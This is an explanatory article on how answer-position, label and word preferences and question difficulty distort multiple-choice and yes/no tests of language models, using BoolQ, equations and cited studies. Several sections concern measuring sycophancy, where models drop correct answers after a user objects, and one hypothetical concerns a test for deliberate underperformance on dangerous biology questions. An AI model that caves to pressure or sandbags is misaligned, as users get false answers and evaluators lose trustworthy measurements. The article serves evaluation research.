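# Controlling for answer position and question difficulty in multiple-choice tests of language models

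## How yes/no and multiple-choice tests are put to language models

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Researchers test these models by asking questions with a fixed set of permitted answers and counting how many the model gets right. Because these tests are so easy to score, people now use them to measure more than knowledge. A researcher can ask the same questions under two different prompts and look at which answers changed to find out whether a model gives in when a user disagrees with it or underperforms on purpose.

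Answers can also change because a model favours option A or the word "yes", or because it is so evenly split between the options on some questions that almost any edit to the prompt changes its answer. A few terms help distinguish these causes. An item is one question with its answer options and any passage it refers to. The answer key records the correct option for each item, and therefore that option's position.

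### BoolQ

Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built *BoolQ* from yes/no questions that people had typed into Google. They took anonymised queries that began with one of thirteen words, such as "did", "is" or "has", and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator then judged whether each question was clear and factual, looked for a passage on the page that answered it, and marked the answer "yes" or "no". This produced about 13,000 items, and they added 3,000 from an earlier Google collection. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, gives the total as 15,942, including 9,427 for training and 3,270 for validation. Evaluators usually use the validation items.

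One item is the question "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" According to the passage, the ice hockey team has reached the finals once, in 2016, and lost to Pittsburgh. The answer is "no", although this is not stated directly in the passage.

"Yes" is the correct answer to 62.31% of the training items, and a program that answered "yes" to everything would score 62.17% on the validation items. The best system that Clark and colleagues trained in 2019 reached 80.4%, which they compare with a human accuracy of 90%. To get that figure, three of them labelled 110 random items, settled their disagreements by discussion, and checked the annotators' answers against the agreed labels. The annotators' answers differed from these labels on eleven items. Six of those items were debatable, and on the other five the annotator had misread the passage. The 90% is therefore an estimate of how reliable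 the answer key is. If the same rate holds for the validation set, about 330 of its 3,270 items have a wrong or arguable key, though a sample of 110 is too small to estimate that number precisely.

Clark and colleagues also noticed that the questions and passages rarely contain negation. A "no" answer therefore tends to require an inference, as in the Sharks example, while a "yes" answer can often be found paraphrased in the passage. BoolQ's "no" items may therefore be harder on average than its "yes" items.

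### With and without printed options

A BoolQ item consists of a question, a passage and an answer, with no list of options. Any order of the options therefore comes from the evaluator's prompt, and even the instruction "answer yes or no" puts one word before the other. lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task*, a guide to a widely used open-source testing program, uses a prompt with no list of options. The prompt contains the passage, the question and the word "Answer:", and the program compares "no" and "yes" as continuations. EvalScope's *indic boolq*, a version of the test in Indian languages, lists "Yes" and then "No" as lettered choices and asks for a letter in reply.

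Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, call the lettered layout the multiple-choice formulation and the layout without a list the cloze formulation. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, argues for printing the options in nearly every benchmark but makes an exception for BoolQ, where there is nothing to compare. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes scoring each multiple-choice task, including BoolQ, in both formulations and keeping the better result. A published BoolQ score may therefore come from a prompt that lists the options in order with letters or from one that does not list them.

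### Reading the answer

Reading the next-letter probabilities is the way to get an answer from a model that takes the least computation. The evaluator ends the prompt where the answer should begin and picks the permitted letter with the highest probability. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes this procedure for four-option questions, where an instruction restricts the model to a single letter and the evaluator rescales the scores for A, B, C and D to add up to one. The same procedure works for the words "yes" and "no".

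This readout goes wrong when the model was about to write something other than a letter, such as "Sure" or a sentence whose first word only looks like an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which the next-letter method would count as answer A. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the most probable letter differs from the option chosen in the written reply. They gave six chat models MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, and used a classifier to identify the option each written reply chose. The two differed on 51.4% of items for Llama2-7b-Chat, whose accuracy was 41.0% when scored by the written reply and 34.9% when scored by the letter. For Mixtral 8x7b they differed on 9.0%. These models are old, and the mismatch shrank with size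 within the Llama family, so the figures are no guide to current systems, but the same error can occur in any model that starts its reply with something other than the letter.

Evaluators can instead compute the likelihood of each full answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation. Let x be the prompt and y an answer made of the fragments y₁, y₂, …, yₘ. Then

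log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁),

and the program picks the answer with the highest total. Every term is negative or zero, so long answers tend to lose, and evaluators often divide the total by the answer's length. With "yes" and "no" as single fragments the length problem disappears, and the method reduces to comparing two next-word probabilities.

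One word may still be more probable than the other before the model has seen any question. A further normalisation corrects for this by subtracting the log-likelihood of the same answer after a bare prompt such as "Answer:". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "yes" has probability 0.30 and "no" 0.25 after the Sharks passage and question, but 0.06 and 0.03 after "Answer:" alone. The model's answer is "yes" by raw probability. But the passage and question made "yes" five times more probable and "no" more than eight times, so after normalisation the answer is "no". The choice of normalisation can therefore change which answer counts as the model's, and Gu and colleagues recommend using no normalisation for BoolQ.

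*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues for using likelihoods because they need no parsing, give the same result every time, and are supposed to reduce the influence of option order. The last claim holds fully only when the prompt omits the options. If the prompt lists them, their order is part of the input and can affect every probability that follows.

The remaining method is to let the model write a reply and then parse it. Evaluators often have to do this because many commercial services do not reveal probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues point out. It is also the closest method to how people use the models. The parser can be a simple rule or a second model. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute, has scorers that search for the correct answer at the end of the reply, or for whatever follows "ANSWER:". *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a set-up in which a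 second model has instructions to find the reply's final choice without solving the question itself. It reports separately when a reply contains no clear choice or several conflicting ones.

Many studies combine these methods, which introduces small scoring rules. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) has two of its models reason in writing first and then reads the letter probabilities. If two letters tie, it picks the one earlier in the alphabet. Exact ties are presumably rare, but when they occur, this rule adds a bias toward earlier letters that comes from the scoring code rather than the model.

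### Place, label and word

Suppose a model is unsure about the Sharks, and something other than the passage determines its answer. It might have a position preference, a tendency to choose the option printed in a certain place, regardless of the option's content. It might have a label preference, a tendency to choose a certain letter or symbol, regardless of which option it marks. Or it might have a word preference, a tendency to answer with a certain word, regardless of what that answer would mean. The table shows the answer each preference would produce if the model favoured the first place, the letter A or the word "yes". The correct answer is "no" throughout.

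| Options as printed, top to bottom | Favours the first place | Favours the letter A | Favours the word "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Yes / B. No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A. No / B. Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B. Yes / A. No | Yes | No | Yes |
| B. No / A. Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In the ordinary layout (top row), all three preferences produce the same wrong answer, so it is impossible to tell from the answer which one caused it. In the second row, a preference for the first position or for the letter A produces a correct answer even if the model understood nothing.

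In real tests, an option's letter almost always matches its position, so researchers had to separate the two deliberately. *GYROval* (2026) summarises Zheng and colleagues' finding as a stronger preference for certain letters than for certain positions. It also cites a study in which 43 models still favoured A after the researchers had randomised the option order, and another that found a preference for the options printed last. *GYROval* concludes that the size of such effects is well established but their direction is not, which seems fair because the preference differs from model to model.

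A prompt can also create a preference for one answer label. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama2-70b-Chat a formatting example that happened to end in "Answer: C", the most probable next letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt simply told the model to start with a letter. The model's written replies to the prompt with the example were spread more evenly over the options, so the preference for C came largely from reading the answer off the next-letter probabilities.

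An average can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test on social bias in which one of the options was "unknown" and every item was shown in all three rotations of the options. Using a single fixed rotation would have misjudged the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, yet 7.8% of the items switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer when only the positions changed. Such a switch is called a flip, which is a change in the content of the chosen option, whatever its letter. For example, a model that moves from "B" to "A" between the top two rows of the table has not flipped, because both letters stand for "no" in those rows, but a model that answers "A" to both has.

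People show similar biases. Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for the tendency to agree with a statement or answer "yes" regardless of content, which an estimated 10% to 20% of respondents do. The psychologist Douglas Jackson gave the same people a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes and a version with every statement reversed. Their scores on the two should have been negatively correlated, but the correlation was positive. In the survey research that *GYROval* cites, respondents also favour the early options when they read a list and the late ones when they hear it. That distinction does not apply directly to a model, which neither reads nor listens in the relevant sense. The remedies may transfer better, since varying the order of a list works the same way for people and models.

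### Difficulty

An item's difficulty is the fraction of answers to it that are wrong under a neutral prompt. If twenty models answer the Sharks item and five wrongly answer "yes", its difficulty for that group is 5/20, or 0.25. For a single model, the evaluator has to ask repeatedly, with some randomness in the replies or small changes of wording, because one answer can only yield 0 or 1.

A question's difficulty figure is meaningful only when reported with the models tested and the prompt used. The same question can be easy for one model and very hard for another, and which of two test formats is harder can also vary by model. Biderman and colleagues gave several models ARC Challenge, a set of mostly four-option school science questions, with and without lettered options in the prompt. Printing the options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0%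 to 26.6%, about what guessing would give. Borchmann found a still larger gain for Llama 3.1 70B, from 64% to 93%. Printing the options can help partly because some questions make little sense without them. For example, nobody can say whether a puppy is the heaviest of several animals without knowing the others.

If the answer key for a yes/no item is wrong, a model that reads the passage correctly is marked as failing, so the item looks hard, especially for good models. A model that says "yes" whenever it is unsure will make items whose correct answer is "no" look hard and items whose correct answer is "yes" look easy, even if it understands both equally badly.

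Question difficulty also interacts with a model's preference for certain answer positions. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that option order matters most when a model is uncertain which of its top two or three options is correct. The paper also describes an experiment by Tamba on four commercial models, in which position bias was statistically detectable only where ordinary accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models were uncertain about too few questions for the bias to show. This fits the conjecture, though four models is a small sample.

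### Conditions and target effects

A condition is one version of the prompt that a researcher uses to ask the items. In a neutral condition, the model gets the Sharks passage and the question. In an objection condition, it gets the same passage and question and answers "no", and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." The researcher then asks for a final answer and compares it with the answer in the neutral condition. *On-Policy Consistency Training* uses a similar design, in which the question format differs between conditions only by an inserted statement meant to bias the answer.

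The target effect is the change in behaviour that the study sets out to measure, here the model's yielding to the user. The researcher observes only a difference in answers. If a model gets 880 of 1,000 items right in the neutral condition and 760 after the objection, the loss of 120 could come from 120 right answers turning wrong, or from 150 turning wrong while 30 wrong ones turned right. These two cases suggest different things about the model. With yes/no items, the difference is even harder to interpret because the model has only one other answer to move to. A model that defers to the user and one that is merely unsettled by the extra message will both end up at "yes", so the effects of answer position, answer word and question difficulty can be mistaken for the target effect.

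## How position and difficulty can imitate a change in behaviour

A short equation shows how word preference and difficulty contribute to the difference between a neutral condition and one in which a user objects. Every control method has to separate their contributions from the target effect.

### What a difference between conditions contains

The equation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and 2.2 at 90%. For item i of a yes/no test, let the log-odds of a right answer be

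neutral condition: θ − bᵢ + kᵢβ₀

tested condition: θ − bᵢ + kᵢβ₁ + τ

Here θ is the model's ability, bᵢ rises with the item's difficulty, and kᵢ is +1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". β₀ and β₁ are the model's preference for "yes" in each condition, which raises the chance of a right answer on "yes" items and lowers it on "no" items. The target effect is τ, which is negative if the objection makes the model give up right answers. A preference for a letter or position is modelled the same way, with kᵢ marking whether the right answer has the favoured letter or position.

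Researchers observe the change in the share of right answers. If all items are about equally hard, the model gets a share p of them right, and a share q have the key "yes", then for small changes

difference ≈ p(1 − p) × [τ + (2q − 1)(β₁ − β₀)].

The bracket contains the target effect plus a fraction, 2q − 1, of the change in preference. In BoolQ, q is 0.62 and the fraction is 0.24, so about a quarter of any change in the preference for "yes" gets counted as target effect. The fraction is zero when the key is balanced. A constant preference also adds nothing to the bracket.

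Ability and difficulty don't change between the conditions, but they determine p, the probability of a correct answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model gets half the items right, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. The same target effect therefore looks about 25 times as large at 50% as at 99%.

### A change in guessing

In a hypothetical BoolQ-like set, 62% of the answers are "yes". A model knows the answers to 60% of the "yes" items and 60% of the "no" items, and guesses on the rest. It guesses "yes" 90% of the time under the neutral prompt and 10% of the time under the tested prompt.

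| Accuracy on | 90% of guesses are "yes" | 10% of guesses are "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Items with the key "yes" | 96% | 64% |
| Items with the key "no" | 64% | 96% |
| All items, if 62% have the key "yes" | 83.8% | 76.2% |
| All items, if 50% have the key "yes" | 80.0% | 80.0% |

With the 62% key, the model's guesses are right 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.1 = 59.6% of the time at first and 40.4% afterwards. Overall accuracy falls by 7.7 points, although the model has lost no knowledge. On BoolQ's 3,270 validation items, that would be about 250 fewer right answers. If the tested prompt contained an objection, the model would seem to have given in to it. If most answers were "no", the same shift would look like an improvement.

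A balanced key corrects the accuracy figure in this example, but it doesn't help a study that counts flips, because at least 32% of all answers still change. It also works less well when the model has partial knowledge that a preference can override. In the equation above, if θ − bᵢ is 1 for every item and the preference for "yes" rises from 0 to 2, accuracy falls from 73% to 61% even with a balanced key. It falls because the preference lowers accuracy on "no" items more than it raises accuracy on "yes" items.

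Changing a prompt's format can shift a model's answers. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, first in a neutral format, as a choice between two labels such as "Valid" and "Void", and then as yes/no questions. On the English tasks, GPT-4o chose the second label 37% of the time, but gave the equivalent answer, "no", 63% of the time. Braun interprets the shift as a preference for the word "no", but the counts don't establish this. When the prompt asked whether the model disagreed, "no" stood for the first label, yet all five models chose that label less often than in the neutral format.

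The effect on accuracy depended on the errors the models were already making. In a task on non-compete clauses, Llama-3.3-70B had wrongly chosen the first label only nine times, so moving towards "no" mostly turned right answers into wrong ones. Mistral-Small had made that error 40 times in a task on confidentiality, and the same move raised its accuracy.

Worked examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that a medical model chose A on 76% of questions when given a few examples, although A was right on 32.2%. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the right answer to every MMLU question at the same letter, repeated this for each letter, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. Adding five examples widened the gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, but narrowed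 it from 3.6 to 2.2 for GPT-5.2. The gap was small for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length before answering. Comparing prompts with and without examples may therefore be misleading for some models but not for others.

The tested condition can itself cause the shift. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one. When a user stated the opposite view with certainty, Claude Sonnet 4.6's "yes" rate across both questions fell by 26.4 points compared with a control without that statement. This was the largest shift among ten models, most of which ran without visible reasoning.

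Average accuracy can completely hide such preferences. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) therefore reports the lower of a model's accuracies on "yes" items and "no" items. Only nine of the 29 models tested beat chance on this measure. In the table above, the lower accuracy is 64% in both columns, which correctly indicates no loss of knowledge. Signal-detection measures separate knowledge from preference more fully.

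### A different mix of questions

Difficulty can produce a false effect even without any preference. Suppose any disturbance to the prompt flips 2% of answers to easy items and 20% of answers to hard items. In a group with 20% hard items, 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6% of answers then flip, compared with 12.8% in a group with 60% hard items.

Suppose a test for deliberate underperformance uses ordinary biology questions as the first group and questions about dangerous biology as the second. The model changes its answers more than twice as often on the dangerous questions, which looks deliberate. With 1,000 questions in each group, the gap is over five standard errors, so a significance test would only increase confidence in the wrong explanation.

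The "hard" items in this example needn't be very hard. If a model answers a yes/no item correctly with probability p, independently each time, two of its answers to that item differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 2% when p is 99% and 20% when p is about 89%, and most evaluators would call both kinds of item easy.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured something close to this. They asked each question repeatedly to see whether the model's answer varied, then had a user suggest a new, wrong option and counted how often the model switched to it. The results for GPT-5.4 on two parts of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were:

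| Questions | Same answer every time | Answer varied | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 7.1% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 20.4% |

These rates imply that the answer varied on about 10% of the economics questions and 41% of the business questions. If economics had the same mix of varying and stable answers as business, its overall rate would have been about 12%. The mix therefore accounts for roughly 5 of the 13 points between the subjects. The rest is a real difference in how readily GPT-5.4 switched, at least when questions are divided this coarsely. Varying answers are an imperfect sign of difficulty, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

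Guo and colleagues did not test a second turn without the user's suggestion, so the suggestion may not have caused all of the switching. Huang and Zhang controlled for this on moral questions by deleting only the user's line and subtracting the flips that still occurred. After that subtraction, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model's repeated answers had been clearly split than on questions where all 21 had agreed.

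Uncertainty therefore adds random flips and also makes a model respond more to the pressure itself, as the factor p(1 − p) would predict. Subtracting the flips seen in a neutral re-ask removes the random ones, but two groups with different mixes of questions can still show different effects of the same pressure. The mix can't explain everything, however. In the models that opinions moved most, about half of the total effect came from questions with unanimous answers, because there were so many of them.

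### Cues that always point to the same letter

Tests of deference need a cue, such as a user's statement that a certain answer is right. If the cue always points to A, following the cue and preferring A lead to the same answer on every item. In the equation, the log-odds of choosing A rise by the effect of the cue plus any change in the preference for A, and researchers can estimate only the sum. If the cue points to A on half the items and to B on the other half, its effect changes direction while the preference doesn't, so researchers can estimate the two separately.

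An early test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user, had this problem. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed Google's Flan-PaLM models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The printed prompt format lists "(A) Agree" before "(B) Disagree", so B is always right, and the user's opinion, when included, always favours A. All but the smallest model disagreed with the sums nearly every time when the prompt included no opinion, but tended to agree when it included the user's.

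The first result rules out a constant preference for A, but not one that appears only with the longer prompt. Deference is the more plausible explanation, because models that were almost always right were unlikely to choose by letter. After additional training meant to reduce sycophancy, the smallest model always agreed with the false sums. Wei and colleagues suggest that it was too small to judge whether claims were true. Its answers are harder to interpret because a fixed preference for A, for the first position or for the word "Agree" would have produced the same ones.

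The same problem arises when any other feature of a prompt always accompanies the one under study. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that reanalysis cannot then separate the effects of the two features, so the researcher has to run the missing condition. They did this for SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before the model's answer with objections made after it. In the two mildest of its four versions, only the early objections named an alternative answer. When the team added late objections that also named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

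A letter preference can also hide a model's tendency to follow cues. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models to give the same answer with and without a cue. One training method appeared to cut Gemma-2-2B's following of wrong cues by 54% when the cue came just after the options. But the trained model answered D on more than half of the questions when given no cue, and a model that answers D regardless will seem to resist every cue that points to A, B or C. When the researchers counted every wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose right answer was the model's favourite letter, the reduction shrank to 18%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same method still cut cue following by 63% under this stricter count, so most of that model's resistance was real.

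### Ceilings and floors

When scores are already close to the maximum, an effect that would raise them has little room to do so, and one that would lower them may barely change them. This is a ceiling effect. A floor effect is the same problem at the minimum. The table applies the same target effect, a fall of 1 in the log-odds, to items with different starting accuracies.

| Accuracy in the neutral condition | Accuracy after the effect | Change in points |
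|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.3% | −1.7 |
| 90% | 76.8% | −13.2 |
| 50% | 26.9% | −23.1 |
| 5% | 1.9% | −3.1 |

If a strong model scored 99% and a weaker one scored 90%, a researcher might conclude that the weaker model was almost eight times as susceptible to pressure, even though the underlying effect was the same for both.

Measures of caving can have floor effects too. In the SycEval audit, Qwen3-4B gave up only 4.7% of its right answers on multiple-choice questions when the prompt had no formatting instruction, which left little room to measure any reduction in caving from an instruction. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested free-form questions, where the model caved 35.6% of the time. Moving the instruction still had no effect on caving, which suggests that the floor didn't explain the lack of effect on multiple-choice questions.

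Even when a model's average score is in the middle of the scale, its accuracy on individual items may have little room to change. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 23.1% on MMLU, about what guessing would give. It was right almost every time when the answer was A and almost never otherwise. Because its accuracy was already near the maximum or minimum on nearly all items, a cue pointing to A could have changed very little.

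Ceiling effects also interfere with counterbalancing. If a model already answers "yes" to one wording of a question every time, a stronger preference for "yes" can only change its answers to the opposite wording. Averaging the results for the two wordings then leaves part of the preference in the result, as Huang and Zhang warn about their own yes/no figures.

Comparing log-odds instead of percentages only partly undoes the compression. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tested 46 models on school mathematics problems in many languages. The amount of web text in a language mattered less for larger models, possibly because these models were reaching the ceiling in languages with a lot of text. A quarter of the scores were above 90%. When the researchers kept only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English, the estimate of this difference shrank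 from −0.265 to −0.188 in log-odds, so they attribute a quarter to a third of the original estimate to the ceiling. They selected whole models by their English score because dropping individual high scores would have biased the estimate, in a way similar to regression to the mean.

### Preference and difficulty in classroom polls

In the examples so far, we could separate the effect of preference from the effect of difficulty. This can be much harder with real data, as an audit of student polls taken during online lectures shows. Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias*, analysed 340,668 answers that 2,807 students gave to 604 polls in an internship programme. They established the right answers from the lecture transcripts, which left 507 usable true/false items.

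Students tended to answer "True", even though "False" was correct on 54.6% of the true/false items. Among students who had answered at least ten of these items, the average student chose "True" 59.5% of the time, and 77% favoured "True". Students were right on 76.9% of the items where the answer was "True" and 64.0% of those where it was "False".

Sharma and colleagues estimate in two ways how much harder a question is when the correct answer is "False". In a model of individual answers that controlled for question type, a "False" answer key multiplied the odds of an error by 1.79, an increase of 0.58 in log-odds. In a model of item difficulty that controlled for how many students had answered, it raised difficulty by 2.30 logits, the unit of log-odds. As a change in the odds of an error, that would be a tenfold increase, far too large for a 13-point gap. The estimates probably differ because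 difficulty in the second model is the ability a student needs to have an even chance of answering correctly. When an item barely distinguishes strong students from weak ones, a small change in the share of right answers greatly changes the ability needed.

The gap, about 0.63 in log-odds, has at least two possible explanations. Students may have a preference of 0.31 for "True", with both sets of items equally hard, or they may have no preference and find the "False" items harder by 0.63. Their tendency to answer "True" isn't independent evidence for the first explanation. Harder "False" items would also produce it, because every mistake on a "False" item is a "True" answer.

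Controlling for question type helps only if items of the same type are equally hard, and the audit uses just seven broad types. Many "False" items were statements with a planted error, which may be harder to judge than a plain restatement of the lecture. Sharma and colleagues therefore claim only an association. Testing the same content in both a true and a false version would separate the explanations.

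Language models show a similar gap. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) reports that three models answered more than 77% of questions correctly when the answer was "yes" and fewer than 65% when it was "no", leaving aside replies that expressed uncertainty. This gap could come from a preference for "yes" or from the "no" questions being harder. Search engines had a much larger gap on the same test, with over 88% on "yes" questions and 32% to 45% on "no" questions for a simulated user who made little effort. Search engines have no obvious preference for "yes", so unless the procedure for reading their results introduced one, at least part of the gap probably comes from the "no" questions being harder to answer from what is on the web.

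## Is random placement enough?

Researchers can handle answer preferences and difficulty with the least work by putting each right answer in a randomly chosen place, asking the same items in every condition, and averaging the results over many items. They need only one answer per item and condition, and they don't need to know which place or letter the model favours.

### What a random answer key does

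Suppose a model knows nothing and chooses place j with probability cⱼ. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any of K places, whatever the model chooses, then

P(right) = c₁ × 1/K + c₂ × 1/K + … + c_K × 1/K = 1/K,

because the cⱼ add up to 1. Always choosing A therefore earns 25% on four-option questions and 50% on two-option questions, and so does any other fixed habit.

The log-odds equation in the previous section implies that a constant preference also can't create a difference between conditions. It can still hide part of a real effect. If the log-odds of a right answer are 1 without any preference, and an objection lowers them by 1, accuracy falls from 73.1% to 50.0%. If the model also has a constant preference of 2 for the first place, accuracy under a random key falls from 61.1% to 50.0%, so the measured effect is about half as large.

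If the model guesses only on items it doesn't know, placing the correct answers at random protects even against a position preference that changes. In the earlier BoolQ-like example, the model guessed on 40% of the items, and its guesses swung from 90% to 10% "yes", which changed accuracy by 7.7 points. If the same swing were from the first printed place to the second, random placement would leave accuracy unchanged on average. Chance imbalance in the placement would still typically shift accuracy by about 0.9 points on 3,270 items and 3.6 points on 200.

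Randomizing the order of the options doesn't make each answer word correct equally often. "Yes" is the right answer to 62% of BoolQ items, so a change in a model's preference for "yes" still affects accuracy.

Averaging reduces only the errors that come from something the researcher varies. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), errors from the choice of items, the wording of prompts and repeated runs shrink as a study includes more of each, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, stays the same however many items there are. Random placement makes the position of the right answer vary between items, so the error it causes shrinks as items are added.

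### What pairing removes

Asking the same questions in both conditions makes the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the gain in precision for two models that answer the same questions, and the same algebra applies to one model under two prompts.

Let xᵢ₀ be the chance that the model answers item i correctly in the neutral condition and xᵢ₁ the chance in the tested condition. These can be written as

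xᵢ₀ = μ₀ + aᵢ

xᵢ₁ = μ₁ + aᵢ + dᵢ

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average accuracies. The term aᵢ is the main effect of difficulty, which says how much easier the item is than the average item. The term dᵢ is the interaction between item and condition, which says how much the item's response to the tested condition differs from the average response. An observed score s is 1 or 0 and equals x plus random noise ε, so

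sᵢ₁ − sᵢ₀ = (μ₁ − μ₀) + dᵢ + (εᵢ₁ − εᵢ₀).

The main effect aᵢ has cancelled, but the interaction dᵢ has not. With n items and K independent answers per item and condition, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(d) + (N₀ + N₁)/K] / n,

where N₀ and N₁ are the average values of x(1 − x) in the two conditions. If each condition used its own random sample of items, Var(x₀) + Var(x₁) would replace Var(d), which makes the variance larger by 2 Cov(x₀, x₁)/n. Pairing therefore helps as long as items that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other.

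As an example, suppose a test has 1,000 items. The model gets the 800 easy ones right 98% of the time in the neutral condition and 96% after an objection, and the 200 hard ones 60% and 40% of the time. Accuracy falls by 5.6 points, from 90.4% to 84.8%. The standard error of that difference depends on the design:

| Design | One answer per item | Ten answers per item |
|---|---|---|
| Different items in each condition | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |
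| Same items in both conditions | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |

The interaction between position and difficulty affects what the result means more than how precise it is. Easy items lost 2 points and hard items lost 20, so the average loss of 5.6 points applies only to this mix of items. Pairing therefore doesn't solve the earlier problem of comparing two groups of questions, such as ordinary and dangerous biology, when one group contains more hard items. Adding items or repeats would shrink the error bars, but the difference between the groups would still be misleading.

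*Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance in right and wrong answers into item difficulty, prompt changes within an item, and noise between runs. It has a related problem, because the prompt component combines a prompt's average effect with the variation in that effect across items. *Brittlebench* treats this component only as an upper bound on what prompt changes contribute.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that generating a new answer usually added more noise than the paired noise from the choice of questions, so repeated answers are often worth collecting. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, pairing lowers the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects larger gains when the things being compared are more alike.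 This should usually apply to two prompts for one model, unless the tested prompt affects some items far more than others.

Reading next-word probabilities removes the noise when the model answers immediately. Miller advises against trying to remove it by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of replies, to zero. In Miller's example, the chances of a right answer on a true/false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets items above 50% right and items below 50% wrong, which triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4. An item at 51% then gets the same score as one at 99%, even though a tiny disturbance can turn it from always right to always wrong.

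Repeating a question also doesn't add items to the test. Ten answers to each of 1,000 questions should be averaged into 1,000 observations, each with less noise than a single answer. Treating them as 10,000 separate observations would make the error bars too narrow.

### Average accuracy after shuffling

In an early study of option order, *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled MMLU's answer options twice and reported that all ten open models they tested did worse. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 75.3% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, and from 51.7% to 38.0% for Gemma 7B.

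The second figure in each pair is the share of questions that the model got right both in the original order and after shuffling, averaged over the two shuffles, not its accuracy on the shuffled test. This share can't exceed the original accuracy, and it is lower for any model whose answers vary at all. A model with no position preference and an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would appear to drop from 80% to 64%. The study therefore shows that many individual answers changed, but not whether the models scored lower on the shuffled test.

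Shuffling can also make a question harder. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU questions listed their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Random placement destroys this order, which matters for numerical questions but hardly matters for options like "yes" and "no".

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, compared accuracy itself. Eight models that reason before answering took 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, each with five options, in the original order and in a shuffled one. Three of them show the range:

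| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shuffled | Right only in original | Right only in shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |

Shuffling the options barely changed average accuracy for any of the eight models. The smallest model gained about as many right answers as it lost, which Ku takes as a sign that its answers varied at random rather than because of position. But the same would be true of a model that always chose A. It would be right only in the original order on about 16% of the questions and only in the shuffled order on another 16%. Ku's better evidence is that no model's answers were spread significantly unevenly across the five letters.

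How often a model's answers change (the flip rate) and how strongly they lean towards a letter are separate properties. *Bits or permutations?* summarises a comparison of 41 model versions on 12 benchmarks. The flip rate varied with accuracy and uncertainty, while the lean varied with a separate estimate of the model's preference for certain option symbols.

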